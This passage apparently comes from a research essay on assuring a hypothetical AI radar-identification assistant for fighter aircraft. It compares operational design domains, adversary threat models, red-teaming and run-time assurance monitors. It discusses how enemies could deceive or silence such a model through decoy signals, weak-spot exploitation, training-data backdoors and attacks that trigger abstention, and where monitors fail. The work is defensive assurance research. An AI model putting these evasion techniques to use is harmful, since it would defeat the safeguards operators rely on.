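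In *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, Wiesbrock (2026) has experts state how often things occur. The method divides the domain into classes and gives each class a probability. Nobody could fill in a probability for every combination by hand, so the modeller gives the frequency of each value separately and adds simple dependencies, for example that high-speed railway lines tend to have gentler curves. An algorithm then calculates the combined probabilities and draws test cases from them. Wiesbrock built a railway model with tracks, signals, weather, road crossings and cars. A research project has used a rudimentary version for exploratory prototyping of tests for an object detector.

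The probabilities also tell the developer how many tests to run. To estimate a small failure rate *p* to within a margin *d*, Wiesbrock uses

n ≥ (z/d)² × p,

where z is 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence. If the radar assistant fails on about 4 per cent of signals and the developer wants to know this to within one percentage point, n is (1.96/0.01)² × 0.04, or about 1,537 signals.

That figure is for a single average. Wiesbrock also shows how to require a result for each group separately, with the example of a detector that passes on average but misses people with dark skin far more often than others. The developer of the radar assistant could do the same for each of the thousand combinations of threat, jamming and decoy. If every combination had a failure rate near 4 per cent, the testing would take about 1.5 million signals, which is easy in simulation.

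I think this would be the most valuable method to borrow from civil practice, because an enemy who switches jamming techniques changes how often each score applies but not the scores. The developer can then recalculate the average for the new mix without retesting. This only partly protects against the enemy, who can still choose the worst pulse settings within a combination.

### Mission data as a domain that already changes

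A civil domain can grow with experience. Kaakai and colleagues give the example of a model used during take-off whose domain stops at Mach 0.4. Heavy cargo aircraft can exceed that speed on take-off, so if the developer learns this once the model is in service, it extends the domain to, say, Mach 0.5.

Air forces do something similar with mission data, the files of known emitters and threats that ground staff load into a combat aircraft. A mission data update let NATO aircraft identify the SA-20 after the F-35s at Spangdahlem had failed to. In the United States, the 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing, formed in 2021, does much of this work. The wing's *350th Spectrum Warfare Group* puts the scale at dozens of systems for four services and 44 partners.

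Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Spectrum Warfare Wing Boss on the Hunt for Tools to Reprogram F-35* describes how aircraft record signals in flight and how, after they land, the data goes to reprogramming centres in the United States. Engineers there work out what has changed and whether it warrants an update. If it does, they rework the file and send it back.

The documented times range from three months in practice to a goal of three hours. An F-35 mission data file typically takes three months, according to Naval Aviation News' *NAWCWD Team Delivers F-35 MDF in Record Time* (2025), although the team finished one early for a Marine squadron on the carrier *Abraham Lincoln*. That file contained more than 100 intelligence changes, according to DVIDS's article of the same title (2024). The wing's commander, Colonel Joshua Koslov, told Breaking Defense (2023) that F-15s and B-52s had received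 updates every quarter, that this was not good enough, and that the "moonshot" was three hours.

Breaking Defense's *Rapid Raven*, on an exercise in early 2024, reported that the wing could now update more than 30 Air Force systems within three hours. But *US Air Force says it's on verge of rapid electronic warfare updates* (Losey, 2024) reported that Koslov described the three-hour update that June as within reach, which suggests that it was not yet routine. The time also depends on the equipment, and Breaking Defense noted that systems with decades-old electronics are much harder to update quickly. Trimble's *Rapid Electronic Warfare Update System Set For F-35 Test* described a planned test of updates for the F-35 within hours of detecting a new radar signal, instead of days or weeks. The longest and shortest times probably refer to different jobs, since a complete file with a hundred changes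 takes more work than an entry for one new signal.

Getting data to and from the aircraft also takes time. Air Force Reserve Command reported that an F-16 received new mission data by satellite during a demonstration flight. But in a reprogramming exercise described by Air Combat Command, a squadron's deputy commander said the data capacity they needed did not match what they could expect.

A trained model would need the same kind of attention. The Australian Army Research Centre argues that military AI must support regular retraining on recent mission data, partly because operational data may be "deliberately adversarial". A new entry in a list of emitters may overlap with an old one but leaves the other entries unchanged, whereas retraining can change the assistant's answers to signals unrelated to the new mode. The developer would therefore have to test the whole domain again and check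 whether the approval still applies.

The two halves of the approach conflict because adding more enemy settings makes the retest longer, while the enemy's changes call for faster updates. Running one test in each of ten billion cells within three hours would take about 926,000 simulated signals per second. That might be possible when six numbers describe a signal, but it would be far harder for a model that works on camera images.

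### Modes that nobody can list

One objection is that developers cannot list a war reserve mode in a table, because the enemy keeps it secret. Kaakai and colleagues describe a civil version of this problem, which they call novelties. These fall inside the written domain because a parameter is missing. They warn that a monitor may be unable to detect a novelty in flight, since a developer who knew how to detect it would have included the parameter. Sometimes a novelty can be detected because it pushes the output outside its permitted range. This cannot happen with the radar assistant, because every output is a valid name from its list.

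A supporter of the approach could reply that the developer needs to know only the family a hidden mode belongs to. A hidden mode still has to work as a radar. The antenna limits its carrier frequency, the transmitter limits its power, and its pulse timing has to let the crew measure distance or speed. Within those limits, a simulator can generate thousands of modes, with steady, stepped or sliding pulse intervals and different numbers of steps. The developer trains the assistant on some families and tests it on others that were left out of training. If the assistant reports most of the unfamiliar modes as unknown, that is some evidence that it would also report a mode nobody has listed as unknown.

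Simulation can't teach the assistant to identify the radar, though. If radars A and B could both step between 90, 130 and 210 µs, a simulated signal with that pattern could represent either. The assistant could learn to report an unknown radar, and perhaps its likely purpose, but not whether it is A or B.

The exercise that Air Combat Command described came close to this idea. Its controllers altered the threat data to imitate wartime reserve modes, and the squadrons had to identify the dangerous unknowns and practise reprogramming. Because the exercise tested people and procedures, it is only weak evidence about trained models.

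I find the reply convincing for hidden modes that recombine features the developer already knows about, as many probably do. It does not help with modes that differ on a feature nobody thought to simulate, and the developer cannot estimate how many of those exist.

### An enemy who reacts to the model

The distribution column causes a deeper problem because the distribution depends on the model in service. An enemy who finds a weak spot in that model can use it every time, so any frequencies the developer wrote down beforehand are out of date as soon as the enemy reacts. *A Systems Approach to Achieving the Benefits of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a paper on British defence, adds that the adversary may be using AI to control the deception.

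Adding more rows does not solve this problem. Separate scores for each kind of signal help the developer see where the model is weak, but to decide which weaknesses to fix, the developer has to plan for the worst case instead of a typical mix of signals.

The natural countermeasure is to update the model so often that the enemy has little time to use what it has learned. How well this works depends on more than the speed of the update. Suppose an enemy needs 10 days to find a weak spot in each new version and exploits it until an update removes it. If the air force notices at once but takes 90 days to produce the update, the enemy has a working deception 90 per cent of the time. With a three-hour update, that falls to about 1 per cent.

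Now suppose the air force takes 20 days to notice. Even with the three-hour update, the enemy has a working deception 67 per cent of the time. Faster reprogramming would hardly change that figure, but noticing within a day would cut it to about 10 per cent. The air force is likely to be slow to notice if the assistant displays a wrong name with high confidence.

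## The case for specifying the enemy's abilities instead

A developer could state which conditions the enemy can choose, rather than predict which ones it will choose. This is a threat model, which describes what an adversary knows, what it can do and what resources it has. The assurance claim for the radar assistant would then give the assistant's highest error rate against any enemy within those limits.

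A list of conditions works in civil aviation because nobody chooses the conditions based on the model's errors. In combat the enemy does, so the developer has no correct figure for how often each condition will occur. But intelligence staff can investigate before a war whether the enemy's transmitter can produce a particular setting, because that depends on the equipment. Similarly, cryptographers have long stated what information and how much computing an attack on a cipher would need, rather than estimating how often someone will try it.

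### Average error and worst error

Let *f* be the assistant, *x* a signal, *y* the transmitter that really sent it, and *P* a distribution of signals and their senders. The average error under that one distribution is

R(f; P) = the probability that f(x) ≠ y when (x, y) is drawn from P.

The assistant's test score of 96.2 per cent, which is an error rate of 3.8 per cent, is an estimate of this quantity. Letting the model abstain doesn't remove the dependence on *P*. For example, the formal guarantees in *Available Guardrails* (2026) apply only to the distribution used for certification.

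Now let 𝒫 be the set of all distributions the enemy can produce. The worst error is

R_worst(f) = the maximum of R(f; P) over every P in 𝒫.

*Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified* (Kostin, Gnecco and Yang, 2025) calls this the robust risk and suggests it for cases where a developer knows something about which changes are possible but has no probabilities for them. Strictly, it is a supremum, because there may be no single distribution that reaches it. For the radar assistant, the threat model defines 𝒫.

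The assistant gets 60 per cent of signals wrong in its weak spot, the rare combination of values described earlier, and 3.5 per cent wrong everywhere else. An enemy that can produce any mix of signals can send only weak-spot signals, so the worst-case error rate is 60 per cent, assuming no other combination is worse.

But perhaps only three signals in ten come from radars whose hardware can produce the weak combination. The worst mix then gives an error of 0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 3.5, or about 20 per cent. To calculate this, the developer needs to know which radars can produce the combination, but doesn't need to predict whether they will.

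Another version of worst-case risk starts from an ordinary input and lets the enemy alter it within a stated region. *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions* (Campi, Carè and colleagues, 2025) counts a prediction as a failure if any alteration in the region would make it wrong. The adversarial risk is the probability of meeting such an input. The paper's method calculates an upper and a lower bound on this risk from the training data, without a separate test set. The user can also try regions of different shapes and sizes, including ones that allow stronger attacks than the model was trained to resist. But the method covers support vector machines and related techniques, which are simpler than deep neural networks, so it would not help with most models a developer is likely to put in a cockpit.

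### What an enemy radar crew can and cannot do

A threat model for the radar assistant could include the following limits, again with invented figures.

| Limit | Assumption | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Transmitter power | The truck that imitates radar A radiates a hundredth as much power towards the fighter | A usable imitation from more than 40 km away |
| Timing | A radar that guides a missile must update the target's position every second | Copying a search radar's 10-second scan while guiding a missile |
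| Cost | The enemy can afford enough trucks to send one signal in ten | A larger share of imitated signals |
| Knowledge | The enemy can watch the aircraft but has no copy of the model | Trying thousands of settings on the model itself |

The 40 km limit arises because received power falls with the square of the distance. A transmitter with a hundredth of the power therefore produces the same signal strength at a tenth of the distance. If radar A's signal falls to 5 dB, the lower edge of the ODD, at 400 km, the truck's signal falls to 5 dB at 40 km.

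Power also limits how a genuine radar can disguise itself. The assistant does worse on faint signals, so a missile crew might turn its transmitter down. Cutting the power to a sixteenth lowers the signal at the fighter by 12 dB, for example from 20 dB to 8 dB. But the crew would lose half its detection range, which falls with the fourth root of power because the radar's signal has to travel to the target and back. The crew could still choose to do this, but a developer can work out how much range it would give up and whether the battery would remain dangerous.

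The cost limit matters most for trucks imitating radar A, whose signals lie inside both the ranges and the distribution. The assistant gets every one of these signals wrong because "truck" is not among its possible answers. Without a limit on the number of trucks, any model that names radar A when it receives radar A's pulses would have a worst-case error of 100 per cent. If trucks can send at most one signal in ten, and radars able to use the weak spot send three in ten, the worst-case error is 0.1 × 100 + 0.3 × 60 + 0.6 × 3.5, or about 30 per cent.

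Unlike the other limits, a limit on the enemy's knowledge is useful only for justifying a figure lower than the maximum over 𝒫, on the grounds that the enemy probably won't find the worst mix. The maximum already covers an enemy who does find it, so a developer who uses the maximum doesn't need to guess how much the enemy has learned.

Electronic warfare researchers already specify limits on an attacker's abilities. In *Bridging Digital Deception and Physical Fidelity*, Xing, Dai and colleagues (2026) study attacks on a model that helps a radar recognise jamming. They assume the attacker has the same ability to send and receive signals as the radar's owner and knows the format of the model's inputs, but cannot see its architecture or parameters. They also cap how far the attacker may change any part of the signal, partly because a transmitter has a limited range of output levels and partly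 because a large change could set off the receiver's alarms. They worked in simulation, and their model sits in a radar, not an aircraft, but their assumptions are examples of what a developer would have to specify.

A National Academies committee found that attacks needing unimpeded access to a model are unlikely to be practical against fielded Air Force systems with ordinary protections. But keeping the model secret may protect it less than this finding suggests. The committee added that an attack developed on a more accessible model may also work on the real one. It briefly suggested considering "battle reserve" models, presumably versions that an air force would hold back until war, as radar operators do with war reserve modes.

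### Support from American defence testing

Two American documents support parts of this approach, though neither proposes replacing an ODD with a threat model. The National Academies want the Air Force to fund red-team research on two scenarios. In one, the adversary has not broken into any computers but uses camouflage, concealment and denial to influence training or degrade the model's performance. In the other, it tries to break in first and then attacks the model. This division starts from the enemy's access, before anyone lists particular signals or decoys.

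The committee looked beyond known attacks mainly because developers design defences against those attacks, and it found that such defences do not work against novel ones. It also reported that a model's ordinary performance often falls as its robustness improves, and that researchers did not understand this trade-off even on standard benchmarks. These findings date from 2023 and describe the research of that time.

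The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) tells government test teams that systems with machine learning will typically need separate assessments of average and worst-case performance, possibly with different methods. A conventional test plan measures performance at selected points and assumes that it changes smoothly between them. This works for an aircraft because engineers know from physics where its behaviour changes abruptly, such as near the speed of sound. For most machine-learning models, no theory predicts where the abrupt changes will be, and failures can be scattered throughout the space of inputs. A conventional plan therefore tends to make the system look more predictable than it is.

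The guidebook also cites the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's recommendation that testers use a system threat model to identify threats, the failures they could cause and suitable test cases. It warns that building and updating these models usually takes considerable expertise and money. The recommendation appears under security testing, and the guidebook leaves AI-specific cyber risks to a later publication, so it does not explain how a threat model would set the limits of a performance claim.

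The clearest statement that the civil list does not transfer comes from research on command and control, the work of directing forces. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) write in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* that developers can specify a driving domain fairly well in advance, by weather, road classes and speeds, but that the command space "is contested and resists comparable specification". They still want testers to specify a bounded mission for the system, and they suggest research on generating adversarial scenarios from that description. So they support adding the adversary to the stated limits more than abandoning the limits.

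### An operational design domain for cyber defence

Cyber defence looks like a good place to find a domain built around an opponent, because one is always present. Kang, Yun and Choi (2026), in *SecODD*, adapt the ODD from self-driving cars to AI agents that respond to attacks on an organisation's computers. Their domain is a set of permitted combinations,

ODD_sec ⊆ A × T × D × P,

where A is the kind of asset, T the time window, D the sensitivity of the data and P the response. In their example, a company lets the agent isolate a computer that is not part of its live services, but forbids it to revoke login credentials across the whole organisation. During maintenance, the agent loses its authority to contain threats on its own. The domain can also widen temporarily. Strong signs of ransomware, together with a fresh check that the system is intact, might allow the agent to isolate a live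 server.

All four parts describe the defender, and none specifies the attacker's knowledge, abilities or resources. The attacker appears elsewhere, in the requirements for logs that the agent cannot rewrite and for red-team evidence from within the declared domain.

Kang and colleagues assessed the framework by working through two invented incidents. In one, the agent misclassifies an approved bulk file transfer as ransomware and cuts off a customer-facing server. In the other, clocks drift apart during maintenance, logins fail, and the agent locks out legitimate users after flagging the failures as an attack using stolen passwords. Using the framework, the researchers found that both actions fell outside the domain and identified the missing safeguards. They describe the results as illustrative and report no measurements from a working system.

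Neither incident involves an attacker, so the exercise is no evidence that the domain would work against one. SecODD does show that researchers in a field with constant attacks chose to define the domain by the AI's own actions, which the defender controls. That is closer to restricting the AI's job than to specifying the enemy's abilities.

### What a red team can establish

A claim about worst error needs a different test from a claim about average error. Drawing more signals from the same collection makes the estimate of the average error more precise, but may never include the signals that cause the worst error. The Department of Defense recommends sequential red-teaming, in which each result guides the next test, to find failures "lurking between the design points of a traditional test plan". If the assistant becomes less accurate as the pulse interval approaches 400 µs, the team tries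 more intervals near 400 µs, then varies the pulse width there. Automated tools can run this search, but they need a simulator that the authorities have accepted as realistic enough.

A red team can prove that a failure exists. If it finds a radar setting that the assistant gets wrong 60 per cent of the time, and the enemy can use it for every signal, the worst-case error rate is at least 60 per cent. The team can also record how much effort the search took. A weakness that three people found in an afternoon with a borrowed transmitter is more urgent than one that took a year and a full copy of the model.

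Showing that no failure exists is much harder. Suppose the six parameters divide the domain into a million boxes, and the assistant correctly handles 3,000 settings picked at random from them. The team can then be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about one box in a thousand contains a failure. Nearly a thousand boxes could still contain one, and the enemy needs only one of those boxes. A guided search is more likely to find a bad box, but if it finds none, the team cannot use this calculation because it did not choose the settings at random.

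For some attacks, even a good search is hopeless. In a backdoor attack, an adversary tampers with the training data so that the model fails only when it receives a particular trigger. The National Academies call testing for every possible trigger "intractable". They suggest that testers plant their own backdoor and check whether a monitor detects the resulting failure. This tests the monitor but doesn't show that the model has no other backdoors.

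Red-teaming therefore gives a lower bound on the worst error, while a safety claim needs an upper bound. Mathematical proof can sometimes supply one. The National Academies cite defences for image classifiers that guarantee the right answer whatever an attacker changes within a patch of limited size. A threat model calls for this kind of guarantee because it covers every change within that limit, including those nobody has thought of. But the committee noted that such methods worked only in fairly restrictive cases, tended to reduce performance and often needed a lot of computing, although newer versions were improving. A proof about a patch in an image also doesn't cover a radar crew that changes its whole pattern of pulses.

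### Are abilities any easier to know?

The main objection is that the enemy keeps its abilities as secret as its war reserve modes. A developer who can't list the modes may not know the transmitter's power or the number of trucks either. *Bayesian Ambiguity Contraction-based Adaptive Robust Markov Decision Processes for Adversarial Surveillance Missions* (2025) illustrates the problem. Its method plans flights for surveillance aircraft that don't know how a threat will behave, but it assumes that intelligence has already supplied a finite set of possible behaviours. A behaviour outside that set is as much of a surprise as a radar mode missing from an ODD.

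Kostin and colleagues study a mathematical version of this uncertainty, in which the training data does not determine the set 𝒫. They take the worst error over every set consistent with the data. The developer no longer has to pick one account of the enemy, but the worst error can only stay the same or rise as more possibilities are included. Their theory is for a linear model. In tests on gene expression data, methods that ignored the uncertainty fell further short of the best achievable performance as more of the data came from unfamiliar environments.

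*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) observes that training for the worst environment tends to produce overly conservative models, tuned to outcomes unlikely in practice. It proposes aiming instead for good performance in, say, 95 per cent of environments. This is sensible when environments vary by chance, but it requires a probability for each one. An enemy who chooses the environment can also pick one from the remaining 5 per cent.

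A better reply to the objection is that physical limits change more slowly than tactics. No study cited here measures this, but there are good reasons to expect it. A crew can change its pulse pattern in seconds if the radar's software allows it, while a larger antenna or a more powerful transmitter has to be designed, built and delivered. An analyst could also calculate some limits from a photograph, such as the most that a dish can concentrate its beam, without knowing any of the radar's modes. The beam's peak intensity is at most roughly (π × diameter / wavelength)² times that of a transmitter that radiates equally in all directions. For a dish two metres wide at 10 GHz, where the wavelength is 3 cm, this is about 44,000 times.

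The reply is convincing for power and for some kinds of timing, but weaker for cost, because decoys can become cheap within a few years. It fails for knowledge, because an enemy who steals the model or recovers it from a wreck gains that knowledge suddenly. A careful developer would therefore assume that the enemy has a copy of the model, as cryptographers assume that an attacker knows how a cipher works.

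Even reliable physical limits may be too loose to help. A modern radar that generates its pulses in software can produce a huge variety of pulse patterns within those limits. If 𝒫 includes all of these patterns, the worst error may be so high that no model would pass. If the developer leaves some out because the enemy seems unlikely to use them, the claim again depends on predicting tactics.

The developer can show that dependence by reporting the worst error for several enemies. In the invented example, that error is about 20 per cent without trucks and 30 per cent when trucks send one signal in ten. An air force that later finds more trucks can recalculate the figure without retraining the model. But if the error is too high for the pilot to rely on the assistant, describing the enemy more accurately won't lower it. The developer would have to improve the model or use it for a task in which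 a wrong answer does less harm.

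## The case for limiting what the AI may do

If a wrong answer can do little harm, the developer needs to know less about when the AI will be wrong. The developer could let the AI advise or act only within limits enforced by a simpler function, and verify that function by conventional methods. As long as the limits held, a new radar mode might make the AI useless for a while but could not make it dangerous, so safety would no longer depend on the inputs staying inside the ODD.

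The idea of limiting a complex controller is older than machine learning in the cockpit. *Certified Control* (2021) describes how the Boeing 777 runs a complex flight controller alongside a second one based on the control laws of the older 747. The second controller keeps the aircraft within the simpler design's flight envelope.

### Run-time assurance step by step

Engineers call this design run-time assurance. A simpler, verified function monitors an unverified one and takes over when the other reaches a limit. The main standard for it is ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). ASTM wrote it for unmanned aircraft but expects parts of it to suit crewed ones.

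The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which has flown on F-16s since 2014, illustrates the steps. It takes over when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. It first has to establish that its data is sound. ASTM gives this job to an input manager, which discards impossible values and checks that related measurements agree. A monitor then compares the aircraft's state with a trigger threshold, set inside the real limit to leave time for a recovery. When the aircraft crosses the threshold, a switch replaces the unverified function with the fallback. In the F-16, the fallback rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. Once the flight path is clear of the ground, the system hands control back.

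The pilot is the unverified function in an example from *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021). In May 2016 a student pilot passed out over Arizona in a turn at nearly 9 g. The F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than 10 seconds while the instructor shouted over the radio to recover. Auto GCAS pulled the aircraft out less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

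The monitor and the fallback respond to a dive in the same way whether a pilot, a conventional autopilot or a neural network is flying. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers therefore don't have to verify the limits again when they change the unverified function. The developer could then replace the model overnight and keep the approved limits, which would ease the conflict between fast updates and long retests. But ASTM warns designers not to use the method to excuse a poor unverified function.

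### AI at the controls of an F-16

The US Air Force has used such limits to let AI fly a fighter. Its X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16, monitors more than 200 limits, according to The Air Current. If the aircraft nears one, a "safety trip" disengages the experimental controls, steadies the aircraft and hands it to a human safety pilot. The system dates from the late 1990s, and the Test Pilot School left it unchanged when it added machine learning in 2022. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, called the AI agents "completely unproven robots" but said every test flight had counted as low risk.

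The safety pilots also had their own switch, but according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, they never needed it during the AI's dogfights. That statement does not cover the automatic trips. An official quoted by the laboratory said the team could update an agent and fly it again within hours, which supports the argument about fast updates.

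A sudden handover is disruptive, so Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tried a gradual one on the same aircraft. Their system mixes the pilot's command with that of a backup manoeuvre:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command, with λ = e^(−βh).

Here *h* is the smallest safety margin the aircraft would have if the backup manoeuvre began now, and β is a constant that sets how early the system steps in. If β is 1, the backup has 5 per cent of the control at a margin of 3, 37 per cent at a margin of 1 and all of it at 0.

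In September 2024 a pilot flew 14 test points while trying to break the limits. The aircraft stayed within its altitude limits of 18,700 and 22,700 feet and out of the forbidden airspace. It exceeded its 4 g limit by fractions of a g because the researchers had used a simplified model of how the aircraft responds to commands. Even a physical limit is therefore only as reliable as the model used to enforce it. The tests don't show how an AI would behave near the limits, because a human was flying.

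### Why altitude is easier to check than identity

A ground collision monitor can be simple because the physics is simple. If the aircraft dives at speed *v* and angle γ, takes *t* seconds to roll upright and then pulls up at *n* g, the height it needs is roughly

v × t × sin γ + v² × (1 − cos γ) / ((n − 1) × g).

An aircraft in a 60-degree dive at 200 metres per second loses 173 metres of height during a one-second roll and another 510 metres in a 5 g pull-up, or about 680 metres in total. The monitor compares that figure with the aircraft's height above the terrain in a stored map.

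The designers also had to decide how early the system may act. In a 1995 study, pilots dived at the ground and started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. The study led to the rule that a recovery starting less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment would not annoy an alert pilot. In the example, the aircraft loses 260 metres in that time, so the system should start the recovery between 940 and 680 metres.

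Every quantity in this calculation describes the aircraft or the ground below it. An enemy can't change gravity or the terrain. It might forge a GPS signal, which is one reason for the input checks, but the aircraft can compare its GPS position with readings from other instruments.

When the AI identifies a radar as an SA-20, the radar may be hundreds of kilometres away, and the only evidence the aircraft has is signals that the enemy chooses to send. No formula gives the distance between a correct identification and a wrong one, so a monitor can't predict a misidentification the way it can predict a collision with the ground, and no manoeuvre can correct one.

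A list of rules could check part of the claim by confirming that a signal matches radar A's usual settings. But *Certified Control* allows trust in a monitor only if its check is sufficient for safety, and this one isn't, because it would accept a truck that imitates radar A and reject a real radar A in a hidden mode. If a few rules could reliably confirm a radar's identity, the developer wouldn't need a trained model.

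ASTM's definition of coverage leads to the same conclusion. Let *D*_M be all the conditions in which the designer can show that the monitor detects misbehaviour, and *D*_R those in which the fallback keeps the aircraft safe. The system's coverage is the overlap,

D_RTA = D_M ∩ D_R,

and ASTM makes no claim outside it. For ground collision, the designer can work out *D*_M from the aircraft's performance. For radar identity, *D*_M would have to leave out every good imitation, and nobody in the cockpit can tell whether a signal is one. The domain that the developer hoped to do without comes back as the monitor's own domain.

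*Synergistic Simplex* (2026) extends run-time assurance from control to perception in autonomous vehicles, so verified backups need not be confined to flight limits. But a vehicle can avoid a collision by stopping for a solid object without knowing what it is. The closest equivalent for the radar assistant is to check where a signal comes from. Two aircraft can locate the transmitter by measuring the signal's direction, and the crew can compare that location with the sites where intelligence has placed missile batteries. This check would expose a decoy truck in an unlikely place, but not one parked where a battery might well be.

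### Limits on advice

If the assistant only advises, it sends no commands that a switch could override, but a simple function can still limit what reaches the display. The most useful limit is probably to let the assistant add a threat or raise its danger level, but never remove a threat or lower its danger level.

Suppose the aircraft also has a conventional threat library, the list of known radars stored in its mission data. For each signal, the verified function compares the library match with the assistant's classification and displays the more dangerous of the two. If the signal matches a missile radar in the library but the assistant classifies it as an air-traffic radar, the display still shows a missile radar. If the library has no match, the signal stays marked as unknown until the crew has other evidence, even if the assistant gives a 99 per cent probability that it is harmless.

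The rule depends only on a ranking of radars by danger, so engineers can check every case. It guarantees that the assistant cannot hide a threat that the library would have shown, whether the signal is inside or outside the ODD. The assistant can still show false threats. A truck that imitates a missile radar would appear on the display, and the pilot might take a longer route to avoid it, using more fuel and perhaps failing the mission. The rule also makes the model less useful, because correctly identifying a signal as harmless no longer removes it from a crowded display.

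The developer could also limit what the assistant's answer can trigger, so that it cannot start the jammer or release a weapon without the pilot's decision. In *The Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in FCAS*, an undated paper on Europe's planned combat air system, Azzano, Boria and colleagues at Airbus favour a conservative attitude to autonomy in weapon systems and warn that advanced algorithms are not immune to fairly traditional deception. A pilot's approval is a weaker limit than an altitude floor, though, because the pilot may be relying on the same false identification as the assistant.

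### What the assistant can do at the boundary

The assistant still needs a way to respond when its answer looks unreliable. One example is a signal at 9.4 GHz with pulses 900 microseconds apart, a combination missing from the training data.

| Response | What the pilot sees | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Flag doubt | "Radar A", marked as uncertain | A busy pilot may read the name and miss the mark |
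| Offer candidates | "Radar A or radar C" | The true radar may be neither |
| Revert to the threat library | The library's match, or "unknown" | The library may lack the new mode too |
| Fall silent | The signal's direction, without a name | The pilot has to identify it some other way |

Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, propose notifying the operator when an assistant reaches the edge of its domain, but concede that this edge could be difficult to detect. Experiments are needed to determine how well a monitor can detect it. The choice among the responses depends on the drawbacks of each.

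Let *p* be the chance that the assistant's answer is wrong, *C*_wrong the cost of a wrong answer and *C*_silent the cost of silence. A correct answer costs nothing. On average, answering then costs *p* × *C*_wrong, so the assistant should abstain when

p × C_wrong > C_silent, or p > C_silent / C_wrong.

If a wrong name carries a penalty of 20 and silence a penalty of 1, the assistant should display a name only when the chance of error is below 1/20, or 5 per cent. At 3 per cent, the average penalty for answering is 0.6, so it should display the name. At 10 per cent, the average penalty is 2, so it should stay silent.

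*ATRO* (2020) traces the idea of abstention to a 1957 paper by Chow and uses the same rule, with the penalty for an error set to 1. On that scale, the penalty for silence here would be 0.05. *When Not to Classify* (2017) observes that a classifier which may reject inputs can minimise risk if the designer supplies the relative penalties. Abstaining is worthwhile only if silence is the less harmful mistake, and *Playing it Safe* (Laidlaw, 2019) argues that it is in many safety-critical uses.

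A fighter needs different error thresholds for different answers. Calling a missile radar harmless might carry a penalty of 100, while calling a harmless radar a missile battery might carry a penalty of 5. If the penalty for silence is still 1, the assistant should say "harmless" only when the chance of error is below 1 per cent, but it may warn of a missile battery when the chance of error is up to 20 per cent.

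The same arithmetic shows when a list of candidates is better than either a single name or silence. Suppose the assistant assigns a probability of 90 per cent to radar A, 9 per cent to radar C and 1 per cent to everything else. Suppose also that listing A and C carries a loss of 0.4 for the pilot's extra effort if the list contains the right radar, and a loss of 20 if it doesn't. The expected loss from naming radar A is 0.10 × 20, or 2. The loss from silence is 1. The expected loss from the list is 0.99 × 0.4 + 0.01 × 20, or about 0.6.

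All of these results depend on a good estimate of *p*. If the truck imitates radar A well, the assistant may put the chance of error at 1 per cent when the answer is certain to be wrong, and under the rule it will answer. Abstaining more often can help, but *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining* (2021) proves that a classifier which abstains to resist attacks loses some of its normal performance, however the designer chooses the inputs on which it abstains.

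### An enemy who switches the assistant off

The main objection to abstention is that an enemy who knows about it can trigger it, silencing the assistant by sending strange signals just before an attack. A better monitor makes this easier because it responds more reliably to anything unfamiliar.

*Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors* (Lorenz and Kwiatkowska, 2021) demonstrated this kind of attack on image classifiers and similar models. The target system checks whether small changes to an input could alter the model's answer and, if they could, passes the input to a fallback. Tampering with the training data made many more inputs fail the check, which moved most of the work to the fallback. An enemy radar crew would not have access to the training data, so the experiments don't show how easily live signals could do the same. But the crew may not need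 that access, since an odd signal is enough to set off a monitor that works as intended.

A first reply is that silence is still better than error. If the enemy sends only signals from the assistant's weak spot, where it is wrong 60 per cent of the time, answering carries an average penalty of 0.6 × 20, or 12 per signal. Forced silence carries a penalty of 1. The pilot is better off because the enemy is now withholding right answers instead of causing wrong ones.

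This reply assumes that silence always carries a penalty of 1, but an enemy can choose a moment when the penalty is higher. If the penalty is 8 when a missile battery may be tracking the fighter, the threshold should be 8/20, or 40 per cent. Suppose the enemy then raises the chance of error on a signal from 3 to 20 per cent. An assistant with a fixed 5 per cent threshold falls silent and incurs the penalty of 8, although answering would have carried an expected penalty of only 4. The developer should therefore let the threshold depend on the situation, and test the assistant against forced silence as well as forced error. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (2023) offers a measure for such tests, which penalises the model for every wrong answer and every rejection that an adversary can cause. The penalty for a rejection can depend on how far the adversary had to alter the input.

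Assessing the harm from each signal separately also misses the combined effect on the pilot. One unnamed signal is a small nuisance, but fifteen at once during an attack could take up all of the pilot's attention. A working group's case study for the European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025) describes a drone operator who loses the link to an armed drone and can't tell whether the cause is jamming, distance or a fault. The group expects a higher workload, more stress and worse decisions. The scenario is invented, so this prediction is expert judgement rather than a measurement.

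Pilots' trust may suffer even after an attack ends. Larwood and colleagues describe how an operator who repeatedly gets useless advice may start to ignore the assistant, though their example, from air traffic control, is also invented. The developers of Auto GCAS had evidence from real pilots, one of whom indicated in a psychological study that a single false fly-up, a recovery with no collision ahead, would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. The designers ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions, and Hobbs and colleagues say this order proved critical to acceptance. Pilots might tolerate more false alarms from an identification aid that goes quiet, because that is less alarming than an aircraft that suddenly pulls up. But an enemy who can cause those false alarms could wear down pilots' trust over weeks.

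### Partial withdrawal and a practised fallback

Graded responses reduce what the enemy gains. The assistant can withdraw only the affected answer and keep naming the other signals, or it can list possible identities for a signal before it stops answering altogether. It can also give the reason, such as that the signal is too faint or its pulse pattern is new. The pilot can act on that reason, because a new pattern from a known missile site is itself a warning.

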